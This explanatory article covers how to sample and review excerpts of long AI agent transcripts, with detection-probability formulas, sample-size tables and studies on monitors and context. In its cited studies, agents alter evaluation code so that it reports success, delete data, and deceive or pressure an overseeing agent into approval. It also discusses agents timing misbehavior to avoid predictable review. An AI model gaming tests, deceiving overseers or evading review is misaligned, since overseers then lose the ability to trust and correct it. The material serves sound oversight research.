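# Reviewing sampled excerpts of long AI agent transcripts with limited human time

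## Why people read only part of an agent's record

An AI agent is a language model with tools for actions such as searching the web, editing files, running programs or sending messages. It works in a loop: the model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, the surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Developers usually keep a record of each run, and people review these records to learn whether the agent did what its users wanted and whether it did anything unacceptable along the way. Agents now produce far more material than people can read, so reviewers read only selected parts. How those parts are chosen strongly affects what a review can establish.

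### What a trajectory contains

The full record of one run is called a trajectory, or transcript. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides this record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, such as the task, the rules it must follow and the list of its tools. The execution is the loop of the model's reasoning, its actions and their results, including error messages. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grade.

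A step in an agent's execution consists of one action, the reasoning before it and the result after it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) writes each step as s_t = (θ_t, a_t, o_t), for thought, action and observation, and a trajectory as the ordered sequence of steps τ = (s₁, …, s_T). In a coding task, for instance, the agent might think that a test fails because a library is missing, run a command to install the library, and get a message that it lacks permission. An excerpt is a series of consecutive steps that a reviewer sees.

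Agent records vary widely in length. In the corpus behind *Locating Hidden Failures*, runs average 10 steps on a set of biology tasks and about 30 on two sets of software tasks, with a maximum of 200. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected 1,140 failed runs with a mean of 156 steps. They caution that datasets divide records into steps differently, so these averages are only roughly comparable. Measuring the amount of text avoids part of this problem. The 32,370 runs in *Interlock* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, average about 84,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. At the usual estimate of three English words to four tokens, that is some 63,000 words, the length of a short novel. One run in twenty exceeds 171,000 tokens. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that take thousands of actions and use millions of tokens. In *Brief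 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined records from a hacking incident that often ran to many millions of tokens.

In everyday use, agents usually work for short stretches. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, to over 45 minutes. These figures are almost a year old and cover only interactive sessions with a single product. Still, they suggest that the difficulty of review is concentrated in a minority of very long records, which come from the runs in which an agent worked longest without a person stepping in. Anthropic also found that humans were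 involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly, it suggests, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### What the final result leaves out

A reviewer short of time could skip the record and check only the result, such as whether the program passes its tests or the customer got the right refund. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which this check misleads. Coding agents have copied a fix from a project's later version history when they were supposed to work it out, and some have altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error also gets the same grade as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of the code. The hardest case for a results check is an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly,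 since its output is identical to that of an agent that never considered it.

One objection is that results are what people care about, and that finding an unforeseen shortcut to a correct answer is itself a sign of ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may fail when circumstances change slightly. The objection has some force when the shortcut is harmless, but very little when the steps themselves do harm, as with the deleted branch.

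Reviewers who read only the end of a record can also miss the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-planning run in which an agent, at step 73, recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for a two-night stay. A later check corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Across their 1,140 runs, the decisive error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. These were ordinary errors in failed runs, so the figures may not apply to deliberate misbehavior.

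### How much a person can read

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that report how long people take to review an agent's record. Three data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, spent an average of about 20 minutes on a customer-support trajectory and 30 minutes on a data-science one. Their task was fairly light, because a language model had already marked steps as wrong and they judged whether each mark was right, with the whole trajectory in view.

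Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, recruited 247 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, to read 300 conversations between two AI agents. Each conversation took them 10 to 40 minutes, although none had more than twelve turns. The participants answered up to four questions about what had happened and then checked the findings of an automated scorer.

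Searching a record from scratch takes longer. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with a background in software and debugging labeled the errors in 148 records. Pisupati and colleagues put the time for one of the coding records at about two hours. TRAIL's records average only 13 logged operations, though a single operation can contain a lot of text.

The table converts these rates into a 40-hour week.

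| Exercise | What the reader did | Time per record | Records per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues, customer support | Checked marked steps | 20 minutes | 120 |
| Pisupati and colleagues, data science | Checked marked steps | 30 minutes | 80 |
| Smith and colleagues | Answered questions, checked findings | 10 to 40 minutes | 60 to 240 |
| Deshpande and colleagues, coding | Searched for all errors | About 2 hours | 20 |

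These figures are upper limits, because nobody reads logs for 40 hours a week without a break, and the records were short by current standards. One person would need about 400 working weeks, or eight years, to read the 32,370 runs in *Interlock* at 30 minutes each. A single record of a million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read once at 250 words a minute.

Researchers who need human judgments on long records mostly have a model read them first. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, the failed runs average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. Unguided reading was too slow, so a language model proposed a few suspect regions in each run, and a human annotator checked them and could move, relabel or discard them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps. A model drafted the labels, and two people then read each complete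 trajectory and decided the final labels. This second method saves less time because people still read the whole record.

A monitor is an automated system, usually a language model, that reads transcripts and scores how suspicious they are. It flags an item when the score is high enough to deserve human review. Flags save reviewers time, but reading only flagged material limits what reviewers can learn about the monitor. In *Counsel*, annotators read only trajectories with at least one flagged step, so their work shows how often a flag was right but not how many errors the monitor missed.

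### Reviewers from outside

The person who judges a record has often had no contact with the agent, partly because whoever set the task was busy elsewhere while the agent worked. This distance is also useful because an agent can influence an overseer it talks to. Smith and colleagues set up situations in which one AI agent needed another's approval for a request that deserved rejection. Instructing the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, and instructing it to persuade raised the rate by 19. Some of that increase may have come from extra chances to approve, because these conversations continued after a refusal while the comparison runs stopped at the first decision. The overseers were also language models, so the results do not measure how easily people give in.

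An agent in conversation with its overseer can influence the overseer's judgment by answering objections and trying again. A person who reads the finished transcript took no part in that conversation, so the agent cannot have influenced them beforehand. The agent's account of its work may still mislead this reader, but the agent cannot adapt it to their doubts.

The drawback is that an outsider doesn't know the work. Smith and colleagues told their participants that they didn't need to be experts or follow the technical details, and gave them a short description of the setting and definitions of what to look for. That may be enough to decide whether an agent made a threat, although two participants who read the same conversation often disagreed. It is much less helpful for deciding whether an agent had permission to delete a database. A colleague might remember that the team agreed last week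 to retire the database, but an outsider wouldn't know this. Similarly, Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether an agent cheated on a task without the full set of instructions it received, which are often split among the task, the surrounding software and the company that supplies the model.

### Three aims of review

People review records to find a particular incident, estimate how common misbehavior is, or discourage it. A sample that suits one of these aims can be nearly useless for another.

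Someone looking for an incident should read wherever it is most likely to be. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking at places such as runs that hit errors and runs that succeeded after suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. The resulting sample is unrepresentative, but that does no harm for this purpose. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Because the event is rare and easy to confirm by hand once found, reviewers should focus on not missing it and can tolerate many false alarms.

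Estimating how common misbehavior is means estimating the base rate, the share of all items that contain it. Here a lopsided sample gives a wrong answer unless the reviewer corrects for the way it was drawn. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading more of the categories that are rare but important, such as conversations about a mental health crisis, which might make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic. Suppose a reviewer draws 100 crisis conversations and 100 others at random, and finds bad handling in 20 of the first group and 2 of the second. The raw share is 22 out of 200, or 11%. Weighted by how common each group really is, the estimate becomes

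0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029,

or 2.9%. The correction is possible because the reviewer knows the size of each group and drew at random within it. With records picked by hunch, there is nothing to weight by.

Any such estimate also covers only the sampling frame, the list from which the reviewed records are drawn. The statistics in *Interlock*, for example, leave out 410 runs that ended abnormally or never finished. Omitting them is reasonable when describing typical lengths, but it could be a serious gap in a review of misbehavior, since a run may have broken off because the agent damaged something.

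To discourage misbehavior, reviewers must sample so that any part of any record might be read. A team that always reads the last ten steps may learn a good deal, but an agent that knows this can misbehave earlier without risk of review. Unpredictable selection therefore matters more for this purpose than efficient selection, and a review can discourage misbehavior even in a week when it finds none. This works only if the prospect of review affects how the agent behaves, which is harder to assume of software than of an employee who could lose a job.

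### A running example

To compare ways of choosing excerpts, suppose a trajectory of 1,000 steps is divided into 100 non-overlapping excerpts of ten consecutive steps each. The review budget, the amount of material people can read in a given period, is 50 steps, so the reviewer can read five excerpts, or 5% of the record.

The numbers are round but plausible. A thousand steps is several times the average in *LongRCA Bench* and well within the range that Kirgis and colleagues describe. Ten steps is close to the window that Dubois and colleagues suggest, about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. At an assumed one minute per step, which is probably too short for steps that return whole files, reading the budgeted steps takes 50 minutes and reading the full trajectory takes nearly 17 hours.

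In the example, all steps are equally long and all excerpts take the same time to review, which is not true of real records. The example also does not specify where the misbehavior is, and it may be in one excerpt or in twenty. The reviewer does not know which when choosing the five to read.

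## The chance that a random sample catches misbehavior

A reviewer who does not know where the misbehavior is can pick excerpts at random, with each excerpt equally likely to be chosen. The detection probability is the chance that a review finds at least one instance of misbehavior when some exists. If the agent cannot predict which excerpts will be picked, this probability depends only on how many excerpts there are, how many contain misbehavior and how many the reviewer reads. For now, we assume that reviewers recognize all the misbehavior they see. Real reviewers miss some of it, so the calculated probabilities are upper limits.

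### The detection formula

Suppose a record has N items, K of them contain misbehavior, and the reviewer draws n at random without reading any item twice. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to pick n items out of N when order does not matter. A draw misses the misbehavior only if all n items come from the N − K harmless ones, which can happen in C(N − K, n) ways. Since every draw is equally likely,

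P(detection) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n).

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much an auditor learns from a random sample of a private dataset.

A simpler version comes from following the draws one at a time. The first item is harmless with probability (N − K)/N, the second with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) if the first was, and so on. When the reviewer reads only a small part of a large collection, taking out a few items barely changes the proportions. Each factor is then close to 1 − p, where p = K/N is the base rate, and

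P(detection) ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n.

In the running example, a reviewer who reads 50 of the 1,000 steps, each picked separately, has a 5% chance of catching the bad step if there is only one. If there are five, the chance of catching at least one is 22.7% by the exact formula and 22.2% by the approximation. Both are slightly below five times 5% because some samples contain two or more bad steps but still count as one detection.

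When reviewers read a fixed share of a collection, its size has little effect on their chance of catching misbehavior. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that reading a tenth of the items finds at least one of five bad ones 41.6% of the time in a collection of 100 and 41.0% of the time in a collection of 10,000. The number of bad items matters much more. Reading a tenth finds at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but finds a single bad item only 10% of the time. Random review is therefore likely to catch widespread misbehavior but will usually miss an isolated act. Reading a fixed share also takes longer as the collection grows. A tenth of 10,000 items is 1,000 items, which few reviewers of agent records have time to read.

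A reviewer can give each item the same set chance of selection, deciding on each one separately, instead of drawing a fixed number. This suits records that arrive in a steady stream, because nobody has to know the total in advance. The drawback is that the sample size varies. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 100 items, half of them bad. Reading exactly one item at random catches a bad one 50% of the time, but selecting each item with a 1% chance does so only 39.5% of the time, largely because this method selects nothing in 37% of cases.

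### Single steps and whole excerpts

A single step is often hard to understand on its own, so reviewers usually read whole excerpts. The formula still applies, but the items are now the ten-step excerpts. In the running example, N = 100 and n = 5, and K is the number of excerpts that contain any misbehavior.

| Misbehavior in the record | 50 single steps | 5 excerpts of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bad step | 5.0% | 5.0% |
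| 5 bad steps in 5 different excerpts | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| 5 bad steps in 1 excerpt | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| 20 bad steps in 20 different excerpts | 64.5% | 68.1% |
| 20 bad steps filling 2 excerpts | 64.5% | 9.8% |

The middle column does not depend on how the bad steps are arranged, because every set of 50 steps is equally likely when the reviewer picks steps one by one. A reviewer who samples ten-step excerpts sees either all ten neighboring steps or none of them, so five bad steps in one excerpt give the reviewer one chance to catch the misbehavior instead of five.

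With five bad steps in the record, a reviewer reads an average of 0.25 bad steps per review under both methods. When all five are in one excerpt, the reviewer has a one in twenty chance of seeing all of them and otherwise sees none. Clustering therefore doesn't bias an estimate of the average, but it makes the estimate much less stable and sharply lowers the chance of finding any bad steps.

Real episodes can cross the boundary between two excerpts. Five consecutive bad steps that start at a random point in the record do so about 40% of the time. Averaged over all starting points, the detection probability is 6.9%. Ten excerpts of five steps would raise it to 8.8% for the same amount of reading. Shorter excerpts are more likely to catch misbehavior that happens in bursts, but each shows less of the surrounding work.

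How much this matters depends on the kind of misbehavior. An agent may delete a database in a single command, which both methods are equally unlikely to catch. An agent that invents figures throughout a long report leaves traces in many places, so five excerpts have a good chance of including one. The difficult case for excerpts is a long episode confined to one stretch, such as twenty steps spent getting around a permission error.

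### How many items to read

Turning the approximation around gives the number of items needed for a chosen detection probability d:

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of items that are bad | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
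| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If misbehavior is ten times rarer, a reviewer needs to read about ten times as many records. At 30 minutes a record, the slower of the two reading speeds that Pisupati and colleagues measured, the 59 records needed at a misbehavior rate of 5% take about 30 hours. The 299 needed at 1% take almost four working weeks, and the 2,995 needed at 0.1% take about 37 weeks.

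These numbers assume a large collection. In a collection of 1,000 records with ten bad ones, reading 258 gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one, instead of 299, because the reviewer never reads the same record twice. With only one bad record among the 1,000, the reviewer has to read 950. The table's figure of 2,995 doesn't apply there because it exceeds the size of the collection.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, apply the same arithmetic to agent transcripts. They looked for flaws in benchmarks, such as answers left where the agent could find them, and asked how many transcripts without a flaw would justify approving a benchmark. They set the highest acceptable rate at 5%, which they acknowledge is arbitrary. Meeting that threshold takes 59 transcripts if the readers miss nothing. They think that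 very low rates can't be ruled out without enormous samples but are probably harmless in a benchmark. That reasoning holds for flaws that slightly distort a score, but not for an agent that destroys data, where one case in a thousand runs could be unacceptable.

### What a clean sample rules out

When a review finds nothing, the same formula shows which rates remain plausible. The highest rate that a clean sample of n items cannot exclude with 95% confidence is the p at which such a sample would still turn up 5% of the time:

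(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a fraction p of records is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen records include no bad ones is about (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A reviewer who finds no bad records in a random sample of 300 can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all records are bad.

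The rule is also used in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They recommend it for samples larger than 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples, though the conclusion is much the same. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a policy that lets an AI agent act unattended after a human has approved ten of its actions. Ten approvals with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%. If all failure rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the eleventh action has a 1 in 12 chance of failing.

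The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a sample would come up clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely high rates were before sampling, which cannot be determined from the sample.

A clean random sample is weak evidence against rare misbehavior, because the sample would probably be clean even if the misbehavior occurred. Suppose a reviewer reads 59 randomly chosen records and finds nothing. The chance of this is 5% if 5% of all records are bad, 55% if 1% are bad, and 94% if 0.1% are bad. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate of 5% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

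Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how much a test result should change someone's beliefs. Her example is AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests for testing language models. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and both rates seem equally likely. After 520 requests without a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Kaur disagrees with critics who dismiss such tests altogether, because a clean result is strong evidence about common harms, and one can calculate in advance how rare a harm must be before that evidence becomes weak.

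A sample large enough to put a ceiling on a rate may still be too small to find a rare case. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an AI agent's research result depended on the experiments it had run. None of 96 fresh attempts made without the earlier experimental history reached the result, so the success rate is at most 4.68%, with 99% confidence. But if the true rate were 1%, 96 attempts would have only a 61.9% chance of including a success.

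All of this requires knowing how many items the reviewer read and how they were chosen. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have published. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, and another counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts each, so neither number can be used as a count of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a denominator may have been rounded, so it does not establish that the count was zero. The paper selects one early example per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is.

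The person who draws the sample can also bias it. Suppose ten of 1,000 records are bad and an auditor sees 100 of the 1,000. A single random sample will be clean, with no bad records, 35% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an owner who secretly draws five samples and shows only the best will have a clean one 88% of the time. They propose that the owner register a fixed list of records with several independent servers. A public source of unpredictable random numbers then determines which records the owner must show. This guards against a hand-picked sample, but not against records missing from the list.

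### A little of many trajectories or much of a few

A reviewer with many trajectories to cover has to decide how many excerpts to read from each. Suppose that each trajectory has 100 excerpts and the reviewer has time to read 100 in total. Suppose also that 5% of trajectories contain misbehavior, and that it appears in 10 excerpts of each of those trajectories.

| Trajectories sampled | Excerpts read from each | Chance of finding misbehavior |
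|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% |
| 20 | 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 | 100 | 5% |

Reading a little of many trajectories works best for catching misbehavior. A second excerpt from the same trajectory is less useful than a first excerpt from a new one, because most trajectories are harmless throughout and reading further in them finds nothing.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For groups of equal size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives it as approximately

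1 + ρ(B − 1),

a formula it credits to Kish (1965). B is the number of items read from each group, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all variation that lies between groups and not within them. If trajectories are either bad throughout or harmless throughout, ρ is 1 and further excerpts from the same trajectory add nothing. If misbehavior is spread evenly over all trajectories, ρ is close to 0 and grouping costs nothing. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would yield an equally precise estimate of the rate.

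In the example above, ρ is about 0.1. Ten excerpts from each of ten trajectories have a design effect of 1.9, so the 100 excerpts provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. The loss can be far greater when the correlation is stronger. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example of 600 segments of brain recordings, in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.60, that are equivalent to about 48 independent segments. Someone who read 600 steps from 30 trajectories, found no misbehavior and applied the rule of three would report an upper bound of 0.5%. If the steps were as closely correlated as those segments, an upper bound of about 6% would be more accurate. This correction is rough, because reviewers seldom know ρ and the design effect describes the precision of an estimate, not the chance of a detection. Still, the number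 of trajectories is a safer guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of steps.

The main reason to read more of each trajectory is that the reviewer has to learn what the task was and what the agent was allowed to do before judging any excerpt. If that takes as long as reading two excerpts, the same budget covers only 33 trajectories at one excerpt each, and the chance of finding misbehavior drops to 15%. Reading five excerpts from each of 14 trajectories gives 26%, and ten from each of 8 gives 24%. The chance is therefore highest at a moderate number of excerpts per trajectory, and the best plan shifts toward fewer trajectories with more excerpts from each as tasks become harder to understand.

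Reading one excerpt from each trajectory can support a claim about the collection as a whole, but it can't show that any particular trajectory was safe. Someone who has to decide whether one was safe must read much more of it.

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so as to cover more of them, and including transcripts of different lengths. Reading only the start and end is quick, but the middle then has no chance of selection, so the detection formulas do not cover anything that happens there. Zhang and colleagues found that the decisive error in failed runs typically came dozens of steps before the end, so a reviewer who skips the middle could miss it. Adding a random excerpt from the middle would give those steps a chance of selection and take little extra time.

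If a reviewer picks a run at random and then picks one excerpt from it, an excerpt in a ten-step run is 100 times as likely to be read as one in a 1,000-step run. Picking from a single list of all excerpts gives each the same chance, but most of the reading will then come from the longest runs. Picking from the single list is better if misbehavior is about equally likely at every step. To estimate what share of runs contain misbehavior, the reviewer should pick runs at random and read enough of each to judge it.

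### Sampling people's understanding

The same arithmetic appears in a proposal to check people instead of transcripts. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, often with little human review (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In response, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors regularly select a piece of research work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it, as in an oral exam. The staff could use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers. If nobody could explain an important part of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it until the staff could explain it.

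Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits it takes to find at least one failure, and their numbers are those in the sample-size table for failure rates of 5%, 10% and 25%. If staff do not adequately understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, and they consider 17 a modest number for three months. At a failure rate of 5%, a 99% chance takes 90 audits, and 17 would find a failure only 58% of the time. Their proposal mainly aims to detect a broad loss of understanding, which a small random sample is well suited to catch. At lower failure rates, they would rely more on warning signs, such as a fall in the time people spend reviewing code.

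Seventeen audits without a failure would be less reassuring than the 99% figure makes them sound. By the exact formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. A team that has lost track of its own system will probably fail on several pieces of work, so auditors would learn less from 17 audits spread over a few teams than the formula implies. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at an AI company, and the failure rates in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

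The paper advises choosing some audits at random, either across the organization or within each unit, and reporting their results separately from those of audits prompted by warning signs. Otherwise, a rise in failures could mean either that understanding has declined or that auditors have become better at picking weak spots. The paper also lets auditors skip a planned audit when the written record already shows good understanding, unless that audit was selected at random. Skipping randomly selected audits by judgment would make the sample no longer random.

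Such a division leaves few random audits when the budget is small. If only five of the 17 audits are random and all five go well, they rule out only failure rates above 45%. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the random part needs a large enough budget to yield meaningful data, but they do not say what share it should get.

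## How much context an excerpt needs

The detection formulas assume that reviewers recognize any misbehavior they see, but their ability to do so depends partly on what the excerpt contains. A command that deletes a customer database looks alarming in any excerpt that includes it, while a payment to the wrong person looks like any other payment unless the reviewer knows whom the user wanted to pay. Some misbehavior is visible only when someone compares several runs that each look harmless alone.

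An excerpt of a single run can take four main forms. The table shows how long each takes to read in the running example, at one minute per step.

| Form of excerpt | Reading time | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1 minute | An act that is wrong in almost any setting | Permission for the act, or a later correction |
| Window of ten steps | 10 minutes | A short episode, such as repeated attempts to get around a refusal | Earlier instructions and facts |
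| Window with the task and a summary of earlier events | 15 minutes, plus 5 minutes once for the task | An act that breaks an earlier instruction | Whatever the summary omits |
| Trail traced back from one action | 1 minute per linked step, plus the time to find the links | Where a harmful act or a wrong figure came from | Misbehavior unconnected with that action |

The third row assumes that the task and each summary take five minutes to read. A reviewer with 50 minutes can then read three excerpts instead of five, so the chance of reading the only bad excerpt in the record falls from 5% to 3%. The added context improves the chance of catching that excerpt only if it raises the recognition rate by more than two thirds, for example from 50% to 85%.

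### Single steps

Single steps are quick to read, and a reviewer can scatter them over the whole record, which avoids the loss from clustering. But the reviewer sees each step without the events around it. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a language model's judgments. They had agents carry out tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking a restaurant and posting the details in a group chat. Four people graded 128 of the runs, none longer than 50 steps, on a total of 1,094 criteria.

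A model graded the same runs in two ways. As a trajectory judge, it received all the screenshots and actions together. As a step judge, it received one screenshot at a time, with the task, the action and the agent's reasoning for that step, and a criterion counted as met if any single step seemed to meet it. The table compares both judges with the human graders using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

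| | Trajectory judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on whether the task succeeded | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa on individual criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria wrongly marked as not met | 69 | About 20 |

The last figure for the step judge follows from its reported accuracy of 81%. The step judge was too lenient, but it rarely missed a criterion that the agent had met. The counting rule partly explains this, because one misleading screenshot was enough for a criterion to count as met. For example, a half-completed booking form can look like a booking to someone who never sees the agent abandon it. The step judge always had the task instructions, so missing instructions do not explain the errors.

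If reviewers flagged a run whenever any one step looked bad, they would probably also miss few bad runs and raise many false alarms, at least for acts that look bad on their own. Single steps would then be useful for finding runs to examine further, but not for reaching a verdict. This extrapolates from Jang and colleagues, who measured task success rather than misbehavior and used a model as the judge.

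### Earlier instructions and facts

Reviewers will miss many violations unless they see something from earlier in the transcript. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes constructed examples of an agent that pays a user's debts. In one, the user asks for a payment to "jake.thompson" and the agent pays "jake.thompsom". In another, the user allows payments only for a resort, and the agent draws on the dining budget. In a third, the user asks the agent to pay the logistics lead, a file identifies this person as Jake, and the agent pays Olivia.

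A ten-step window around the payment might show nothing wrong in any of these cases. Adding the task would reveal the misspelled address and the use of the wrong budget, but not the problem with the payment to Olivia, because the lead's name is in a file the agent could have opened hundreds of steps earlier. To catch that payment, the reviewer would need a summary that included the lead's name.

Whoever writes the summary may not know which facts will matter. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries written under this condition. A language model read each trajectory once and wrote a chronological record of the agent's actions, with their recipients, amounts and outcomes. It did not see the rules that the record would later be used to check, and it was told to leave out any judgment. A second model then received one rule and the record, without the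 original trajectory, and scored how likely a violation was. The researchers used 900 trajectories from three collections of agent tasks and computed most of the correct answers by script.

On a set of office and personal tasks, a check took about 2,100 tokens with the event record and 30,000 with the full trajectory. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about six minutes to read the first and an hour and a half to read the second. Writing the record also uses tokens, so the method used fewer in total only when checking two or more rules. For eight rules, it used about a fifth as many as checking with the full trajectory.

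Reading less did not generally make judgments worse. Accuracy here is AUC, the chance that a violating trajectory gets a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, and 0.5 is chance level. On rules that combine several facts, the smaller model scored 0.777 with the event records and 0.706 with full trajectories. A larger model scored 0.713 with full trajectories. Most of the gain came from a single rule, which forbids sending email to anyone whose address the user did not mention. When the smaller model first listed the relevant actions in the full trajectory, its accuracy did not differ significantly from its accuracy with the event records, but it had to reread the 30,000 tokens for every rule.

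The records worked less well when the evidence was something other than an action. On computer-use tasks, where most of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, they scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full trajectory. They also did worse on rules about what a message said. On customer-service tasks where the customer could also use tools, the records often left out who had taken an action, which led to false alarms. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the record. They recommend keeping the original trajectories and having a person read them before any decision with serious consequences.

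An event record is therefore useful alongside an excerpt but a poor substitute for it. The record shows what the user asked for and whom the agent paid, while the excerpt shows the wording of a message or the contents of a file. A reviewer who suspects that the record omits something can also search the full trajectory for a name or an amount, which takes much less time than reading it.

### Trails traced back from an action

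A reviewer can also start from an action with large consequences, such as a payment or a deletion, and trace it back through the steps it relied on. In the travel-planning run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the reviewer would work back from the final budget to the lodging total and then to the misread hotel prices, and could skip most of the steps in between.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated method of this kind for groups of AI agents that pass work to one another. The method represents each message or result as a point in a graph, with arrows to the later work that uses it. An automated auditor can check only a limited share of these points. Each check covers the chosen point and everything that fed into it, back to the previous check on each path.

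To decide where to check, the system gives each unchecked output u a weight:

w(u) = (rounds since the last check of the agent that produced u) × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on u).

An output that nine later ones depend on, from an agent last checked four rounds ago, has a weight of 4 × 10 = 40. An output that nothing depends on, from an agent checked one round ago, has a weight of 1. The system adds up the weights of all unchecked material that reaches each point in the graph. It then places checks one at a time, each where it would reduce this total most. A check is most useful where it separates a lot of unchecked work from many later results.

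In the experiments, a fifth of the agents were told to inject false claims or corrupted results. When the auditor found a problem, the system discarded the affected work and repeated it. With targeted checks on 40% of the candidate points, the groups scored 0.860 on logic questions, compared with 0.820 for the same number of random checks. On an open-ended research task, the scores were 0.902 and 0.821. These scores measure the quality of the finished work after repairs, not the share of bad acts that the auditor caught.

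More checking also produced more false alarms. On runs with no planted errors, the auditor raised no false alarms when it checked 20% of the points. When it checked 40%, it wrongly objected to 4.7% of the logic runs and 6.0% of the research runs. When it checked every point, those rates rose to 12% and 16%.

The method is harder to apply to a single agent's record than to a group's, where messages show who used whose work. A single agent usually has much of its own history in view at every step, so almost any earlier step could have influenced a later one. The reviewer has to infer the links from file names, figures and the agent's stated reasons, which may be wrong. A trail also includes only what led to the chosen action. If an agent copied private data early in a run and never used it again, the trail traced back from its final answer would not include the copying.

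### Evidence spread over several runs

Some misbehavior leaves no decisive evidence in any one record, so neither a longer excerpt nor the full trajectory is enough. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, derives a limit on what anyone can tell from a single record. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations that a reviewer blocks and the share of harmless records that the reviewer approves. Let P₀ be the distribution of records when the agent complied with a rule and P₁ the distribution when it broke the rule. If the reviewer approves every record in some set A, then

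balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of P₀(A) − P₁(A) over all sets A. No reviewer can therefore do better than ½ + ½TV. If compliant and violating records look exactly alike, TV is 0 and the best result is 50%, the same as guessing. The same argument applies to excerpts.

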